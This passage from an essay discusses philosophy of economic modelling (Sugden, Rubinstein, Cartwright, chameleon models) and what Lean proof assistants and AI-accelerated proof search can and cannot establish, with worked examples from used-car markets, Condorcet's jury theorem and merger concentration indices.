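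### Sugden on credible worlds

Sugden thinks that people get from model to world by induction. Someone who has seen racial segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. He treats a model as another case like these cities, imaginary but one that could have been real. He compares it to a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as people like them would.

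Sugden has in mind Thomas Schelling's model city. Schelling scattered two kinds of coin over an eight-by-eight board, leaving some squares empty. A coin stays put if, for instance, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. The board soon divides into sharply separate areas, even though the rule lets a coin stay where it is outnumbered two to one. Sugden tried many versions on a computer and kept getting the same result. He had no proof that it must happen, and he didn't think the model needed one.

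A proof assistant therefore has little to add to one of the two models that Sugden admires most. A theorem about Schelling's board would turn his confidence about model cities into certainty, but it would not strengthen the less certain step from model cities to real ones. That step depends on whether the model's inhabitants are believable. Sugden distrusts models in which people reason brilliantly in one situation and follow crude rules of thumb in another for no apparent reason, because this suggests that the modeller "cobbled together" assumptions to get a result. A kernel will still accept a proof about such a model if the proof is valid.

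### Rubinstein on fables

Rubinstein sees little difference between a model and a fable. The teller of a fable invents a situation, leaves out distracting details and offers a moral that may be useful in real life. Rubinstein holds that economic models, like fables, come from observing the world but "are not meant to be testable".

One of his own fables shows how sensible assumptions can lead by valid steps to an absurd conclusion. Adam, in the Garden of Eden, enjoys up to two apples a day and judges every trade by one fixed ranking of lifetime plans. He is impatient enough that on a day when he has no apple, he would give up two apples tomorrow for one today, and on a day when he has one, he would give up one apple tomorrow for a second one today.

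Adam would rather have two apples tomorrow than one tomorrow and one the day after, and he would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow. He therefore prefers one apple today to one apple on each of the next two days. Repeating the argument, each extra day of waiting doubles the number of daily apples he would give up for one apple now. If the apples start after 17 days, that number is 2¹⁷ = 131,072, enough for about 359 years. Adam expects to live for 120 years at most, so he would give up an apple a day from then until his death for one apple now.

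Lean would accept this proof. Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions avoids absurd conclusions when applied far from the situations it was designed for, and he doesn't think an absurd conclusion always makes a model uninteresting. For him, then, a valid proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and the reader has to judge where the conclusion applies.

Another of Rubinstein's fables bears on the first welfare theorem, which Kaliszyk and Parsert formalized. He and Michele Piccione modelled a "jungle", where nobody owns anything and the strong take what they want from the weak. Under some smoothness assumptions, the outcome is Pareto efficient, as it is in a competitive market. Few people would take this as an argument for living that way, so a machine-checked proof that markets are efficient is a weaker argument for markets than it may seem.

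### Cartwright on rigour

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepts some unrealistic assumptions in models and objects to others. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), she compares a good model to Galileo's experiments with rolling balls. Galileo made his planes as smooth as he could so that friction would not hide the effect of gravity, and a model can remove disturbing influences for the same reason. But she warns that other unrealistic assumptions can be "totally misleading". According to her later paper *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?*, economics has few basic principles, so its models need many assumptions about the structure of the situation to yield any interesting conclusion. This makes it risky to apply the conclusion elsewhere.

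The used-car model has an assumption of this kind in the value of the worst car. Suppose the worst car is worth a to its owner instead of nothing. At price p the average car on offer is worth (a + p)/2 to its owner and ¾(a + p) to a buyer, so buyers will pay p as long as p is no more than 3a. If there are plenty of buyers, the price rises to that limit or until every car is for sale:

| Worst car | Best car | Cars that sell |
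|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | None |
| $2,000 | $20,000 | Those worth up to $6,000, or 22% of the total |
| $5,000 | $20,000 | Those worth up to $15,000, or 67% |
| $6,667 or more | $20,000 | All |

Sellers know more than buyers in every row, yet the last row has as much trade as a market where neither side knows anything about individual cars. Setting the worst car's value to zero is part of what produces the result, unlike polishing a plane, which removes a disturbance.

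In the Oxford lecture *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, Cartwright (2025) defines a rigorous argument as one that is valid and has warranted assumptions. A proof assistant's kernel can check the validity. She argues that economics can be exact only in "small worlds", settings where economists know how to treat every factor that matters and how to combine their effects. One of her examples is Sudhir Anand and Ravi Kanbur's 1995 study of social spending in Sri Lanka. Their model uses a single number for the effect of such spending on living standards in every developing country at every time. Cartwright sees no good reason to think such a number exists. A statistician could prove in Lean that a method estimates the number correctly under the model's assumptions, but the proof would be no evidence that the number exists.

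She also discusses Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right the larger the group is, with the probability approaching certainty. If that probability is 60% for each voter, the majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 voters about 98%. Without independence, the result can fail completely. If all 101 voters copy their answer from the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

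Later theorists relaxed these assumptions. The result still holds when voters differ in competence, provided the average is above one half, and it also holds under some kinds of dependence between voters. Cartwright advises either extending an exact result like this or giving up the exactness and applying it to the world as a tendency, in this case that democracy is good at finding the truth. By a tendency she means what a factor tends to contribute, which people can combine with knowledge from other fields.

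A proof assistant can certify a theorem but not the looser lesson that people draw from it and apply. The theorem's exact conditions are still worth stating with the lesson, because the lesson can fail when they don't hold. For example, people take from Condorcet's jury theorem the lesson that a majority tends to be right more often than a single voter. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

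### Choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion

In practice, a theorist can also start from the conclusion and look for assumptions that imply it. The economist Deirdre McCloskey makes the point with what she calls the A-prime, C-prime theorem: if assumptions A imply a conclusion C, then some assumptions A′, as close to A as you like, imply a conclusion C′ as far from C as you like. She complains that theorists can keep producing such pairs forever without measuring anything.

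This claim is informal, since nobody has defined how close two sets of assumptions are, and some results are more robust than it suggests. Black's argument, for example, works for any odd number of voters and any number of sites along the road. But cases that fit the claim are easy to find. Swapping A and B on one of three ballots turns a consistent majority ranking into a cycle, and raising the value of the worst car to a third of the best car's value takes the market from no sales to every car being sold.

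Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, described a related abuse in a 2014 essay on what he called chameleon models. Such a model has assumptions with little connection to the world, but people use its conclusions to argue about policy. When someone questions the assumptions, its defenders answer that it is only a theoretical exercise, then later cite it on policy again. One of his examples is a model in which banks do best to borrow heavily. The model leaves out deposit insurance and conflicts of interest, which are among the main reasons critics want banks to borrow less. A Lean proof would not address the critics' objection to the model, which concerns its assumptions rather than its algebra.

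Pietro Ortoleva, a theorist at Princeton, describes a similar process as the ordinary way to do theory. In the Markus' Academy series, he contrasts mathematicians, who set out to prove a conjecture, with economists, who usually want to illustrate a mechanism. Economists go back and forth between assumptions and proofs until defensible assumptions produce the desired insight. Ortoleva calls this a search for a fixed point and observes that AI speeds up each round. He suggests giving an AI a vague intuition and asking for three minimal models that capture it, with a note on what is fragile in each. He also recommends asking, when a statement turns out to be false, which assumption would make it true.

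This differs from a chameleon when the assumptions are defensible, meaning that the theorist can support each one with evidence. It then doesn't matter that the insight came first. If the assumptions merely sound reasonable, the existence of a model that yields the insight shows very little, because the search was designed to find one.

### Do cheap proofs make this worse?

AI systems could make it easier to find a model that supports a chosen policy. Suppose that each reasonable-sounding model of a market has a one in ten chance of supporting the policy, independently of the others. A lobbyist who has time to work out five models has a 41% chance of finding at least one that supports it. With an AI system that works out 50, the chance is 99.5%. In either case, the public sees only one model, with a correct proof. Statisticians know the same problem from researchers who run many tests and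 publish only the one that worked. Lean can list every foundational axiom a proof depends on, but that list doesn't show how many other models the lobbyist tried.

A certificate may also make people trust the model more than they should. Nobody seems to have tested this for Lean proofs, but one of Rubinstein's surveys found something similar for formulas. He asked Israeli students how many of 196 workers a company should keep in a recession. Profits would be highest with 100 workers, though the company would still make money if it kept everyone. Given a table of profits, 49% and 45% of economics undergraduates at two universities chose the most profitable number, compared with 16% of mathematics students. Given a formula instead, about 75% of each group chose it. Many of them knew there was a trade-off, since they expected a real manager to fire fewer people. Answers to a questionnaire may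 not reflect what people would do at work, but the formula seems to have drawn the students' attention away from what it left out.

But a critic can search as quickly as a lobbyist. Reworking somebody else's model under a different assumption used to take weeks or months, and few people had a reason to do it. If the model exists in Lean, a critic can change one hypothesis and ask an AI system to prove or refute the old conclusion. Defenders of a chameleon model can still call it only an exercise, but they will find it harder to cite in support of a policy once everyone can see that a more realistic assumption reverses the result.

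Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that much of theoretical economics already consists of checking whether results survive changes in particular assumptions, and that this gives grounds for believing the results. Such checks become much easier when proofs take little effort to produce, but their value depends on the range of assumptions varied. A result about Schelling's board may hold on both squares and hexagons and at different thresholds, while every version assumes that people can move wherever they like, which rents and landlords prevent in real cities.

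Which effect is larger will depend on whether anyone tests the model's assumptions. When a bank regulation or a merger is at stake, each side has the money and motive to test the other's assumptions, so making proofs easier to produce should leave the public better informed. An ordinary journal article has no such opponents, so nobody may ever try the variants that its author dropped. Journals could ask authors who use AI to list the versions of the model that failed, which would take little work because the agents' logs already contain them.

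### What formal tools can test

A proof assistant can confirm that a model's assumptions are consistent by checking an example that satisfies them all. For the used-car model, a list of prices and a distribution of values would be enough. Consistency is a weak requirement, but a model built in a hurry to reach a conclusion may not meet it.

A theorist can test whether a result needs an assumption by dropping it, as Kaliszyk and Parsert did with convexity, and looking for a proof or a counterexample. For small voting problems, a SAT solver can run this test for every combination of conditions.

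It is often better still to prove where the conclusion changes. In the used-car model, let the worst car be worth a and the best b to their owners, and let any car be worth k times as much to a buyer, where k is between 1 and 2. Buyers will pay p as long as k(a + p)/2 is at least p, so every car sells exactly when

a/b ≥ (2 − k)/k

For every car to sell, the worst car has to be worth at least a third of the best if k is 1.5, and at least two-thirds if k is 1.2. One economist might publish the theorem that nothing sells and another the theorem that everything does, and both would be right under their own assumptions. The inequality covers both cases and shows what to measure. It is also harder to misuse, because nobody can quote it in favour of one conclusion without giving values for a, b and k.

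These tools vary only what somebody has written into the model. The inequality still depends on the values being evenly spread and on a single number describing a car's quality. It also leaves out warranties and dealers with a reputation to protect, which Akerlof discussed as ways real markets reduce the problem. A person who knows the used-car trade has to notice such omissions.

### What counts as a market

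Antitrust law shows how much can depend on an assumption that comes before any theorem. The antitrust economist Brian Albrecht told Lichtenberg that the big disputes are about how to define the market and "aren't about proving results in a model". He didn't think AI could formalize market definition yet.

Take the index that American regulators use to measure concentration, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent. If firms with shares s and t merge, the index rises by

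(s + t)² − s² − t² = 2st

A proof assistant can confirm this at once. Suppose that two chains each sell 30% of the organic groceries in a city. If organic groceries are a market, their merger raises the index by 1,800 points, to at least 3,600. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a merger is presumed to harm competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800, so the presumption applies to this one. If the market is all groceries, and each chain sells 3% of them, the index rises by 18 points and the presumption doesn't apply. Both calculations use the same theorem. To choose between them, a court needs to know how many shoppers would switch to an ordinary supermarket if organic food became more expensive.

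Kominers hopes that formal tools will make people state their model before they choose a statistic, which could help people avoid misusing the concentration index. If firms sell identical products and each decides how much to produce, a standard result is that their average profit margin, weighted by market share, is proportional to the index. If they have the same costs and compete on price instead, two firms can be enough to push the price down to cost, and the index is then no useful guide to margins. A library that states both results with their assumptions would make it harder to use the index in an industry where it is uninformative.

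The parties would still need evidence on how the industry's firms set prices to show which model fits. Some disputes don't reach that stage. Albrecht's example was the appeal in the Google search case, where the parties argued over the exact meaning of words in the earlier Microsoft decision.
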